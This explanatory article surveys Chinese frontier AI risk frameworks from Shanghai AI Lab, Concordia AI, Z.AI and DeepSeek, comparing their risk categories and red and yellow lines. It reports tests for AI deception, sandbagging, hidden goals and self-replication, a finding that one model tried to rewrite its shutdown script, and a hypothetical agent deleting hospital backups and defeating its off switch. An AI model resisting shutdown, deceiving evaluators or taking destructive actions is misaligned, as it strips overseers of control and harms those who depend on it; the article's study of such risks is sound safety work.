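# Frontier AI risk management frameworks published by Shanghai AI Lab and Chinese AI developers

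## What a frontier framework is, and which ones exist in China

A frontier AI risk management framework, or frontier framework, sets out how to identify, measure and limit severe risks from the most advanced AI models, and how to oversee the people who do this work. The idea began in the United States in 2023. The research organisation METR proposed it, Anthropic published the first such policy in September, and OpenAI followed before the end of the year. The main Chinese documents began to appear in July 2025, when Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a general framework. They published a second version a year later. Concordia AI then wrote a companion document for downloadable models with the developer Z.AI, formerly Zhipu. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy for its own models.

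These documents use much of the same vocabulary but differ in status, and advice in one of them is easy to mistake for a promise.

### Frontier models, weights and hosted safeguards

Frontier AI means general-purpose models whose abilities approach or match those of the most advanced models. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing code, answering a chemistry question and drafting a letter. The definition is relative, so an unchanged model can fall behind the frontier as stronger ones appear. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from Concordia AI and Z.AI, applies the comparison only to "risk-relevant domains". On that reading, a model that trails its rivals in most subjects but equals them at breaking into computer systems still counts as frontier AI.

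Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights. Anyone with the file that contains them and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and let customers use the model through a website or a programming interface (API). Others release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Many people call these models "open source", but Tse and colleagues point out that most of the releases leave out the training data and pipeline. They also stress that a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot recall the weights once thousands of people have copied them.

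A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add hosted safeguards, such as filters that screen requests and answers, monitoring for suspicious use, and the power to shut abusive accounts. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) points out that when DeepSeek releases a model's weights, the download doesn't include the guardrails on the company's servers. A downloaded model keeps its training to refuse dangerous requests, but a user with modest technical skill can often undo that with a little further training. DeepSeek and Z.AI both publish weights, so the Chinese documents have to address the loss of these safeguards from the start. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, mainly sell access to models that they host.

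### What a framework fixes in advance

A frontier framework is meant to settle in advance which findings will change a decision to train or release a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this an "if-then" structure. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so its report describes the practice from the developers' point of view.

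It describes two thresholds, which a developer applies in order. A capability threshold marks an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the developer released the model without extra protection. A deployment threshold is then used to decide whether the model, with that protection added, is safe enough to release or train further. Suppose a developer sets the capability threshold at being able to guide a person with little training through making a known chemical weapon, and testers find that a new model can do this. The developer may still be able to release the model, but first adds safeguards, tests the protected model, and compares the remaining risk with the deployment threshold. If the risk is still too high, the developer holds the model back or pauses further training.

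Writing the limits down before testing matters because, by the time results arrive, a developer has spent heavily on the model and may have a competitor about to release a similar one. A limit chosen then is likely to sit just above whatever the tests have found. If the limit was published a year earlier, outsiders and the developer's own safety staff can check the decision against it. In early guidance to AI companies, the UK government described much the same practice, in which companies specify thresholds in advance, attach particular safety measures to each, and are ready to pause if the measures are not in place.

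The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that risk estimates for frontier AI are more qualitative than those in nuclear engineering, where risk limits are often probabilities based on recorded failure rates. It also says that when estimates for frontier AI include numbers, these often come from expert opinion. Deciding whether the condition in an if-then rule has been met can therefore require considerable judgement.

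Frameworks also leave most AI harms to a company's ordinary policies. The Forum reserves frameworks for risks that meet four conditions. The model must add danger beyond existing tools such as search engines. The harm must be very large (severe injury to many people, or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars). There must be a credible way for the harm to happen, even if it is unlikely. The harm must also be liable to happen quickly or be irreversible.

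### Guidance, company policy, pledge and state standard

At least four kinds of document go by similar names. They differ in who speaks to whom.

Guidance is advice to developers in general, and the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI is an example. Shanghai AI Lab builds models and studies their safety. Concordia AI calls itself an independent social enterprise for AI safety and governance. It also runs a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models and publishes the newsletter *AI Safety in China*. Neither organisation has any authority over another developer's releases. In the laboratory's first large use of the framework, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), it tested 18 models from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and none of its own. The laboratory could sort those models into classes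 of risk without asking the companies, and the companies took on no duty as a result.

That report and its successor, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* version 1.5 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), have the framework's name in their titles, but they are test reports. The rules they apply are in the framework itself.

A company policy lays down what one developer will do with its own models, so it can settle which models it covers and who decides, which general guidance cannot do. The clearest Chinese case is the policy of DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that describes itself as a research team exploring artificial general intelligence with an open-source approach. According to the business newspaper 每日经济新闻, in *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), DeepSeek presents the policy as its internal framework for assessing and managing systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm from the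 most capable general-purpose models. The policy covers models that DeepSeek itself develops, according to the technology outlet IT之家 in *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026). An internal ethics committee supervises the policy and, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* explains, must approve the release of weights for models above the lowest risk tier. DeepSeek can still amend the policy, and the document on its website is a summary (摘要).

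A signed pledge is a single text in which several companies promise to act. The best-known example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. By the Frontier Model Forum's count, more than a dozen leading firms then published their own frameworks, which contain the actual thresholds.

The remaining group is state standards bodies. In September 2026 TC260, a Chinese standards committee for cybersecurity, issued its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the guidance of the national internet regulator. It is far broader than a frontier framework, with guidelines for people who develop models, build applications on them, operate those applications or merely use them. It is a standard only in a loose sense. The committee writes in the preface of building practical consensus, and the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged the previous version to be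 a possible technical reference and a foundation for future policy thinking, which is much weaker than a binding rule. That previous version, TC260's 2.0, came out in 2025 and shares no authors with the Framework 2.0 that Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published in July 2026.

### Where the Concordia AI and Z.AI document belongs

The open-weight framework of November 2026 is harder to classify because Z.AI, which helped write it, is also one of the developers its advice is meant for. Z.AI grew out of technology transfer from Tsinghua University and makes the GLM family of models. Three of the framework's eight contributors come from Z.AI and five from Concordia AI. A reader could reasonably take Z.AI's name on the cover as a sign that the company has accepted the framework's rules.

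The paper's wording does not support reading it as Z.AI's company policy. Tse and colleagues address the whole field, writing "We recommend that AI developers" and "developers should". No clause obliges Z.AI to test, delay or withhold a model, or gives a committee there the power to decide. On the central question of whether to release a given model's weights, Tse and colleagues accept that different actors "will reach different conclusions about the same model" depending on their tolerance for risk. A company policy would have to settle how much risk the company will tolerate. The paper also states that it offers no definitive answers, and it invites others to build on the work.

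Z.AI followed a central piece of the document's advice some months before the advice appeared. The document uses as an example the company's own release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, when Z.AI gave vetted security partners access first, then opened the model more widely, and published the full weights last. This careful release sets a precedent, but the company remains free to handle its next model differently.

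The document is best classed as guidance, though Z.AI, a co-author, will have to decide whether to follow it. Z.AI's involvement gives the document some weight that purely outside advice lacks, because critics can compare the company's later releases with recommendations its own staff helped write. A short statement from Z.AI that it applies the framework to every GLM model would make the guidance company policy.

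### The documents by date, and the companies without one

| Date | Document | Author | Kind | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | Guidance | Developers of general-purpose models |
| July 2026 | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0 | Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | Guidance | Developers of general-purpose models |
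| September 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | TC260 | Document of a state standards body | Developers, application builders, operators and users |
| November 2026 | Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework | Concordia AI and Z.AI | Guidance | Developers of frontier open-weight models, and those who host or adapt them |
| 3 December 2026 | AI Systemic Risk Management Policy (summary) | DeepSeek | Company policy | DeepSeek itself |
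| Early December 2026 | No published framework of their own known | Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | None | None |

The last row reflects only public documents. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and MiniMax may well have internal rules for dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek describes its own policy as an internal framework, and outsiders can read a summary only because the company chose to publish one.

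Some of these companies have taken safety measures or changed how they release models. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported on a new safety department at ByteDance and on cyber offence restrictions for Kimi, Moonshot AI's line of models. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba kept the model's weights closed in November, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships. Closed weights let a developer use safeguards on its hosted service, whatever its reason for closing them. But these steps lack the defining element of a frontier framework, because an outsider cannot learn from them which test result would stop the next model.

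The Carnegie Endowment found Alibaba and Huawei among the organisations acknowledged in version 2.0 of TC260's framework, a state document. Their contribution shows that the companies take part in the Chinese debate on AI risk, but no published rule covers their own release decisions.

Chinese developers adopted this type of policy later than many foreign developers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which predates DeepSeek's publication, lists twelve developers with such policies. They include the large US companies, South Korea's Naver and the United Arab Emirates' G42, but no Chinese developer.

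## Which harms the documents cover

The if-then rules in a frontier framework apply only to the harms it lists. Any other harm has no threshold, so no test result about it can stop a release. The Chinese documents agree on most of the harms to list, and so does the European Union's code for general-purpose AI. They disagree about loss of control and differ from several US companies on manipulation.

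### The categories and where they meet

Cyber offence is the use of a model to break into, disable or damage computer systems. Almost any model that writes code can help an attacker a little, so frameworks set a higher threshold. METR's sample framework for developers sets it at attacks so sophisticated that they typically require well-resourced human experts.

Biological and chemical harm covers helping someone make or spread a disease agent or poison as a weapon. According to 刘, DeepSeek is concerned that AI lowers the barrier for malicious people, for example by helping them design and develop a weapon. General knowledge of how a virus infects a cell is far from enough to do this, so Shanghai AI Lab also tests whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure, a task for which an amateur would otherwise need an experienced colleague.

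Large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation means changing what many people believe or do, usually through deception or unfair pressure. The category is meant to exclude honest argument, but the two are hard to separate in practice. Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 test report counts a significant shift of opinion as successful persuasion and manipulation, and a good argument can also produce such a shift.

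All of these cases involve somebody misusing the model, but loss of control can happen without misuse. DeepSeek describes it as people losing the ability to reliably steer, modify or shut down a model, and ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that the category includes models that copy or improve themselves without human direction.

An accident is unintended harm from a fault or mistake, while people can still correct the system. Tse and colleagues give two examples that matter for open weights. A company may unknowingly weaken a downloaded model's safety training by training it further on harmless data. A flaw in a popular model may also cause many products built on it to fail together.

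Wider social harm builds up across a society, and no single model or event accounts for it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and many others, puts gradual effects on employment and education in this category. It treats crime, false information, failures of critical systems and catastrophe separately. Most frontier frameworks leave out these gradual effects, since a developer can hardly test before release how a model will affect the job market.

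### Four headings and seven test areas

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI sort harms into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risk. Misuse includes cyber offence, biological and chemical harm, and manipulation. Systemic risk here means danger that arises from how AI systems and people interact and that nobody can identify from one model's abilities alone.

The July 2026 revision kept this grouping. Tse and colleagues, who adapted version 2.0 for open weights, use the same four headings, so any change version 2.0 made to the list of harms falls within those headings. They also list the areas in which version 2.0 sets red lines, or outcomes that must never happen: cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Accidents and systemic risk are on the list of harms but not among those areas.

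The laboratory's 2025 test report has seven areas instead of four headings, mainly because loss of control is too broad to test as one thing. It is also too dangerous to wait for. As *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) points out, the real event would become fully observable only after containment had failed. Testers therefore look for abilities and habits that could lead to it, and Shanghai AI Lab chose three:

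- Strategic deception and scheming. The tests check whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, and whether it deliberately does badly in an evaluation to hide what it can do.
- Self-replication. An agent (a system that carries out tasks of many steps largely on its own) copies its weights, its code and the software it needs onto other machines, and gets the copy running without human supervision.
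- Uncontrolled AI research and development. A model appears to follow the goal that its developers set while it secretly works towards another.

The US companies Anthropic and OpenAI use a similar name in their frameworks for a different worry, mainly that models could speed up AI research so much that safety work falls behind. This could happen even if no model hid anything.

Three more areas fall under misuse. The seventh area is collusion, in which several agents work together to defraud people. The laboratory classes it as a systemic risk and did not assign it a risk zone, reasoning that a single model's abilities cannot determine how dangerous collusion is. Accidents have no test area, probably because they depend heavily on where people deploy a model and what they connect it to.

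### The lists side by side

Companies can sign the EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, including those to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

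For the US companies, the table uses the versions that the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compared in November 2025: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 and Meta's Frontier AI Framework 1.1. Companies revise these documents often, and later versions may list different harms.

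| Document | Cyber offence | Weapons | Manipulation | Loss of control | Accidents | Wider social harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, 2.0 | Yes | Biological, chemical | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under "systemic risk" |
| Concordia AI and Z.AI | Yes | Biological | Yes | Red lines only | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | Yes | Chemical, biological | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Yes | Yes | No fixed category | No fixed category |
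| Anthropic, 2.2 | Watched, without a threshold | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | No | In part: automated AI research | No | No |
| OpenAI, 2 | Yes | Biological, chemical | No | In part: AI self-improvement | No | No |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 | Yes | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Yes | In part: AI research, and early work on deceptive models | No | No |
| Meta, 1.1 | Yes | Chemical, biological | No | No | No | No |

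A list of harms can go out of date, so a longer list is not automatically better. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only Meta, whose list is the shortest here, had committed to scanning for new kinds of risk after deployment or using what it found to update its analysis. Tse and colleagues write that they will update their list as new risks emerge. According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, DeepSeek will follow public reports and research about its released models. This could alert it to a new danger but does not by itself add a category.

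### DeepSeek's list and the European one

DeepSeek's four categories match the Code's four, except that they omit radiological and nuclear harm. The red lines in version 2.0 of the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI framework fall in nearly the same four areas, so the match alone does not prove that DeepSeek copied the Code. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek's policy refers to the framework's red-line categories.

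The wording is stronger evidence that DeepSeek used the European Code as a template. DeepSeek's definition of loss of control follows the Code's almost phrase for phrase. DeepSeek also holds that risk depends on a model's tendencies and the resources it can use, as well as its abilities, which is a distinction the Code makes too. For example, a model that can deceive but shows no tendency to do so presents a different risk from one that also tends to deceive.

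DeepSeek and Shanghai AI Lab use the term "systemic risk" differently. IT之家 quotes DeepSeek as treating "systemic risk" and "frontier risk" as synonyms and tying both to a model's "high-impact" dual-use capabilities. The AI Act likewise defines systemic risk through the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. In the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI framework, systemic risk is one of four categories and includes collusion between agents. A cyberattack is therefore a systemic risk under DeepSeek's policy but a misuse risk under the Shanghai AI Lab framework. DeepSeek's policy has no separate category for collusion.

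DeepSeek has a practical reason to use European terms. The AI Act's systemic-risk rules apply to any sufficiently capable general-purpose model on the EU market, even if its weights are free to download. A developer that wants to start from the Code can also use METR (2025), a public-domain template that turns the Code into a framework with blanks to fill in.

DeepSeek's omission of radiological and nuclear harm is defensible, though the company is not known to have explained it. The hard part of building a nuclear bomb is getting the fissile material, which states guard closely, and a chatbot's advice does little to help with that. A private company would also struggle to test a model's knowledge of weapon design, because most of the correct answers are secret. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological harm as an area it is still researching and sets no formal threshold for it. The case for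 leaving out radiological devices, which spread radioactive material with ordinary explosives, is weaker. Hospitals and factories use such material, so it is easier to obtain than fissile material, and advice on handling it could help an attacker more.

### Why some lists leave out manipulation

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, included persuasion as a tracked category. The second version, from April 2025, moved the subject to the company's usage rules and its guidelines for model behaviour. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025.

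The argument for leaving manipulation out is that frontier frameworks deal with sudden or irreversible harm, while manipulation usually works slowly, through many messages whose effect is hard to separate from that of everything else people read. Nobody has a convincing measure of how much persuasive skill is too much. A company that hosts its model can also watch for networks of fake accounts and close them, which may do more good than setting a threshold.

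A developer that releases its model weights mostly can't use that last remedy. Tse and colleagues add that people who run a downloaded model can remove any marks that identify text or video as machine-made, which makes a large campaign cheaper to run and harder to trace. If DeepSeek or Z.AI relied on usage rules to prevent manipulation, they would have little means of enforcing them. The World Internet Conference also counts damage to the reliability of information among the risks that have already caused considerable harm.

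In Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 tests, most models had already reached the yellow zone for persuasion, which calls for stronger safeguards. This is a weak reason to keep the category, because changing an opinion in a test dialogue is far from swinging an election, and the yellow-zone threshold may be too low if most models already reach it. The category is also politically difficult because someone has to decide which persuasion is harmful. In a country that restricts political speech, a broad definition could cover arguments that the authorities merely dislike.

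### Do open weights make loss of control more likely?

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list because they say there is "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than proprietary release. They leave out systemic risk, as Shanghai AI Lab defines it, for the same reason. Their document is a companion to a framework that already covers loss of control for every kind of model, so they list only the risks that openness changes. They still adopt that framework's red lines for loss of control and commit to adding the category if evidence appears.

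There is a good argument for their position. A model that tends to resist correction learned to do so in training, and it has the same tendency whoever's server it runs on. Some of the most worrying scenarios, such as a model secretly shaping its own successor, would happen inside the developer's laboratory and don't require the model to be released. Open weights also let outside researchers examine a model's internal workings, and some research into making models controllable depends on that access.

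DeepSeek nevertheless tests for loss of control before it releases weights, running every candidate for open release through all four of its risk areas with the hosted safeguards switched off. A result from Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) supports this precaution. According to ChinaTechNews, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment but, by Concordia AI's account, did not review or revise it. Concordia AI staff helped write the open-weight framework.

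Those figures bear on the question that Tse and colleagues raise. If filters on the developer's servers prevent more than two thirds of such attempts, a downloaded copy is harder to control than the hosted model, at least in this respect. But the figures come from one model and one kind of laboratory test. A person who runs a copy can install other filters or cut the power, and tampering with a script in a test falls far short of escaping human control. The result shows that hosted safeguards can restrain this sort of behaviour, but it is still unknown how often their absence would lead to serious harm.

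DeepSeek's approach is still easier to defend. Tse and colleagues ask whether openness adds to the danger, whereas DeepSeek has to decide whether a particular model is safe to release permanently. An unnecessary test takes some time and computing power, but a danger missed before release remains in a model that people keep using. Few developers have much other protection against loss of control. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that measures against it were the weakest part of companies' plans for treating risk, with a median score of 6%.

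### An agent that does damage nobody intended

The two Concordia AI frameworks have a category for accidents, which DeepSeek's policy lacks. Suppose a hospital tells an AI agent to free up space on its servers, and the agent deletes the backups. A week later, the hospital cannot restore its patients' records. This is an accident. No attack was involved, and it does not meet DeepSeek's definition of loss of control, because an engineer who noticed in time could have stopped the agent with one command.

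If the engineer does notice and sends the command, the agent might rewrite its shutdown script so that it can keep working. That would fit DeepSeek's definition of loss of control, even if the agent was only trying to complete its task, because people would have tried to stop the system and failed. The damage to one hospital would still be too small for most frontier frameworks to cover.

Other definitions divide the two cases differently. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* requires a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm, and evasion of monitoring to occur together, so an agent that defeats its off switch in full view of the engineer may not qualify. METR's sample framework is broader and includes behaviour that gets round human oversight or pursues unintended objectives, provided that the harm is large. The first case might also count under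 that framework if it caused enough harm.

The most useful test is whether a person who tried to intervene would have succeeded. Even this is uncertain when an agent acts very fast. If it can wreck a power grid in four seconds, people may have no time to use a working off switch, and whether they could "reliably" shut the system down is a matter of judgement.

Whether a harm is labelled loss of control or an accident affects what the developer has to do. Signs of loss of control give DeepSeek a reason to withhold a model's weights, whereas a model that obeys every command to stop but makes careless mistakes could pass in all four of DeepSeek's risk areas. Developers usually respond to an accident by fixing the model, which is harder with open weights. The developer of a hosted model can fix a fault for every customer at once. If the hospital's agent runs on a downloaded model, the hospital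 or its supplier has to install the new version, and Tse and colleagues note that nothing guarantees they will.

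## Red lines and yellow lines in the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI framework

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI use two kinds of limit to define how close a model may come to each harm a developer has identified. A red line is an outcome that must never happen. A yellow line is an early-warning sign, and a developer that sees it has to strengthen its safety measures before the model gets close to the red line.

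Red lines and yellow lines are part of a six-stage process: identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter issue about that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, lists these stages for version 1.0 of the framework, and Tse and colleagues list the same ones for version 2.0.

### What a developer does at each stage

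At the identification stage, a developer works out how its model could cause severe harm and who or what would trigger it. Shanghai AI Lab's web page *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* lists a different source of threat for each of the four categories of harm. Misuse comes from malicious outsiders, and loss of control comes from a model's tendency to undermine control. Accidents come from an operator's error or a model's misjudgement in critical infrastructure. Systemic risk comes from a mismatch between the technology and the institutions around it. Knowing the source helps a developer choose investigators, since studying what criminal groups want takes different skills from testing how a model behaves under pressure.

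At the threshold stage, the developer defines the outcomes it will not accept (red lines) and the signs it should treat as warnings (yellow lines). The framework supplies both, so a developer can adopt them unchanged, as Tse and colleagues did for open-weight models. Decisions on release, access, safeguards and oversight depend on these lines.

During analysis, the developer uses tests and estimates to look for evidence that a model has crossed a yellow line. Tse and colleagues spread this work over the model's whole life, from planning before training to monitoring after release. The framework also recommends methods that engineers already use, including fault trees and event trees. In a fault tree, an analyst starts from a disaster and works back through the failures that would have to coincide to produce it. In an event tree, the analyst starts from an initial event, such as a model finding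 a software flaw, and follows each branch forward to its consequences.

At the evaluation stage, the developer compares its findings with the lines and places the model in a risk zone. In its 2025 test report, Shanghai AI Lab attaches a consequence to each zone. A green-zone model can go into routine use with continuous monitoring. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled deployment. For a red-zone model, the developer suspends development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

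Tse and colleagues label the zones "broadly acceptable", "tolerable" and "unacceptable". British safety regulators have long used much the same terms for nuclear plants and factories, where "tolerable" means that people put up with a risk in return for some benefit, provided the operator keeps the risk under control. The yellow zone works in a similar way. Tse and colleagues also recommend that developers keep reducing the risk until it is acceptable, so a model can change zones over time.

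For the yellow zone, version 2.0 offers risk mitigations including bank-style identity checks on users, limits on what users can send to a model and receive from it, and oversight of where and how customers deploy it. These work only while the developer controls access to the model.

Version 2.0's governance measures focus on the developer's own organisation, including risk committees, review boards and internal lines of accountability. These matter most when a result is unwelcome. If an engineer finds a week before launch that a model has crossed a yellow line, they need to know whom to tell, and that person needs the authority to delay the launch.

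### The lines in each area

The table reconstructs the red and yellow lines from the laboratory's 2025 test report and web page and from Tse and colleagues' account of version 2.0. It gives only the general sense of each line, and the framework's own wording is more detailed.

| Area | Red line: an outcome that must never happen | Yellow line: signs that the laboratory has tested for |
|---|---|---|
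| Cyber offence | A cyberattack that threatens public safety or national security | The model gets from analysing a weakness to working attack code by itself |
| Biological and chemical harm | A biological or chemical attack of similar gravity | The model corrects faulty laboratory procedures, or reasons well about dangerous agents and does not refuse to help |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Manipulation on a scale that threatens the public | The model shifts opinions markedly, especially by hidden or unfair means |
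| Loss of control | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it | The model deceives its testers, secretly pursues a goal of its own, or copies itself to other machines unsupervised |

The red column describes states of the world, while the yellow column describes what a model does in laboratory tests. However, Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 test report describes yellow lines more broadly, as concrete threat scenarios that could contribute to an unacceptable outcome. These scenarios require an attacker and a setting as well as a capable model. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), an earlier paper on which the laboratory drew, defines the yellow line more simply as the point where a system's capabilities approach a dangerous level. Models need only basic testing until they reach that point, after which developers must provide more rigorous assurance.

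If the yellow line is a level of capability, a good enough test can show whether a model has crossed it. If it is a threat scenario, the tester also has to know something about criminals, power grids or gene-synthesis companies, and two competent testers may disagree.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* page distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which human oversight gradually shrinks. The framework and the laboratory's tests for deception, hidden goals and self-replication concentrate on the active kind, so the passive route to a red line seems to have no warning sign. If a bank's staff stopped checking the decisions of an obedient and honest model, and after ten years nobody there could take the work back, the model would not have failed any of those tests.

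### From version 1.0 to version 2.0

The July 2026 revision kept the six stages, the two kinds of line and the three zones. The clearest change is in how the framework groups the areas that have lines. At the launch of version 1.0, Concordia AI named the same seven areas that the laboratory used in its 2025 tests. In Tse and colleagues' account of version 2.0, loss of control is a single area, where uncontrolled research, scheming and self-replication would most naturally fit. Collusion between agents no longer appears among the areas. The advantage of a single red line for loss of control is that it also covers routes nobody has thought of yet, but testers still have to look for each warning sign separately.

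The framework has narrowed persuasion to "large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation". This brings it closer to the severe harms that frontier frameworks are meant to address, since a model that talks one customer into a bad insurance policy harms only that customer.

The yellow zone may also have become stricter. The 2025 version asked for strengthened mitigations and controlled deployment, while the newer version, as Tse and colleagues describe it, requires enhanced safeguards and authorisation. Under the newer wording, someone must approve the release and can later be asked to justify it. These differences are drawn from descriptions of the two versions, and comparing the texts line by line could reveal others.

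### One ability, two settings and two attackers

The framework uses E-T-C analysis to judge the risk a model's abilities pose. Assessors must consider the deployment environment (E), threat source (T) and enabling capability (C) together.

The deployment environment covers where a model runs and under what constraints, including its users, applicable law and available oversight. A threat source is anyone or anything that could trigger harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or the model itself. An enabling capability is an ability that makes a harmful scenario possible when the model runs without additional safeguards. Tse and colleagues single out "bottleneck capabilities", whose presence or absence most directly determines whether the harm can happen.

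In a hypothetical case, a model can read the software that controls a city's water pumps, find an unreported flaw, and write code that exploits it. It cannot break into the water company's network or identify which pumps an attacker would have to stop to cut off water to the whole city. The red line here is an attack that leaves the city without water.

The developer is considering two environments. One is a closed laboratory at a security company, where twelve named engineers use the model on machines with no internet connection and a supervisor reads the logs. The other is a public API, open to anyone with an email address, through which the model can act as an agent with internet access.

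There are also two possible attackers. One is an amateur with a grudge against the water company and no technical training. The other is a criminal group that has already stolen passwords to the company's network and includes a former pump engineer. A reasonable assessor might place the four combinations as follows.

| | Amateur | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratory | Green: the amateur cannot reach the model | Yellow: the group might bribe one of the engineers |
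| Public interface | Yellow: the amateur gets attack code but has no way into the network | Red: the model provides the one thing that the group lacks |

The model has the same ability in all four cells, but the cells differ in whether that ability is the only thing the attacker lacks. The criminal group already has a way in and knows the pumps, so it needs only the attack code, which it can get through the public interface. The amateur lacks the code and almost everything else needed for the attack. The combination is still yellow because an amateur with working attack code can sell it to people who know how to use it.

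The developer can choose the environment but not the attacker, so it should judge each environment by its worst combination with an attacker who can get in. This makes the closed laboratory yellow and the public interface red.

In the closed laboratory, the developer could require background checks and have a colleague approve any code an engineer wants to export. If bribing one person would then achieve nothing, the assessor might move this deployment to the green zone, which would allow routine use with monitoring.

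The developer has to suspend the public release. It can then block requests for attacks on industrial software, check the identity of anyone who wants that function for legitimate security work, and remove the agent's access to the open internet. Testers then pose as the criminal group and try to get the attack code. If they keep failing, the assessor could justify moving the public service to yellow, with a controlled deployment that a responsible body has approved. Green would be hard to defend, because the model still has the ability and only the safeguards prevent the group from using it.

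The framework allows another assessor to fill in the table differently, but whoever assigns a zone has to state which environment and which attackers they are assuming. This is a problem for the laboratory's own test reports, which place whole models in zones. A model has no single environment, particularly if it belongs to another company and thousands of customers use it in different ways. Placing a model in the green zone is therefore a judgement about the model in an assumed setting.

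### The AI-45° Law

Red and yellow lines were part of a broader principle, the "45-degree law", before they became part of the framework. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, presented this principle at the World AI Conference in 2024. It holds that AI safety should advance in proportion to AI capability. The name comes from a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. A 45-degree line represents equal increases in both, and a developer whose models fall below it has let capability get ahead of safety.

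The principle has had some official support. At the 2025 conference, Concordia AI heard Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at China's economic planning agency, call it a leading domestic example of thinking about frontier safety. Zhou made it more specific that year by proposing a scale from L1 to L5, with stricter safety standards at higher levels. An L4 system can outperform 99% of human experts in many fields, and Zhou argued that such a system must be able to reflect on itself to stay safe.

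The "law" is only a rule that people ought to follow. Capability and safety do not rise together automatically, and the laboratory's 2025 tests found that safety scores were falling among newer models in several areas.

The AI-45° Law is hard to apply as a rule because capability and safety have no common unit. Capability might be measured by a score on a mathematics exam, and safety by the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. Nobody knows how to convert one into the other, and rescaling either axis changes the angle of the line. Developers can infer from the principle that they should put more effort into safety as their models improve, but not how much more.

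Keeping pace may also not be enough. Suppose a developer improves its filter so that 2% of dangerous requests get through instead of 4%, making the service twice as safe by that measure. If the new model is so useful that it attracts ten times as many dangerous requests, five times as many will get through as before.

Red lines address part of this problem because a developer whose model is in the red zone has to stop, however well its safety work has kept pace with capabilities. The 45-degree principle is more useful as a guide to budgets and research priorities in the years before a model reaches the red zone. It also lets the laboratory argue for safety without arguing for slower progress, which probably helps explain its appeal to an economic planner.

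### What connects a test score to a red line

A red line specifies an outcome, but a laboratory can only test what a model does under controlled conditions and infer whether that outcome would follow. In the case of the water pumps, testers might find that the model writes working attack code for eight of twenty practice systems. To conclude that a city would lose its water, they have to assume that the model would do as well against real equipment, that an attacker would get past the safeguards, that the same attacker could break into the network, and that nobody would notice in time.

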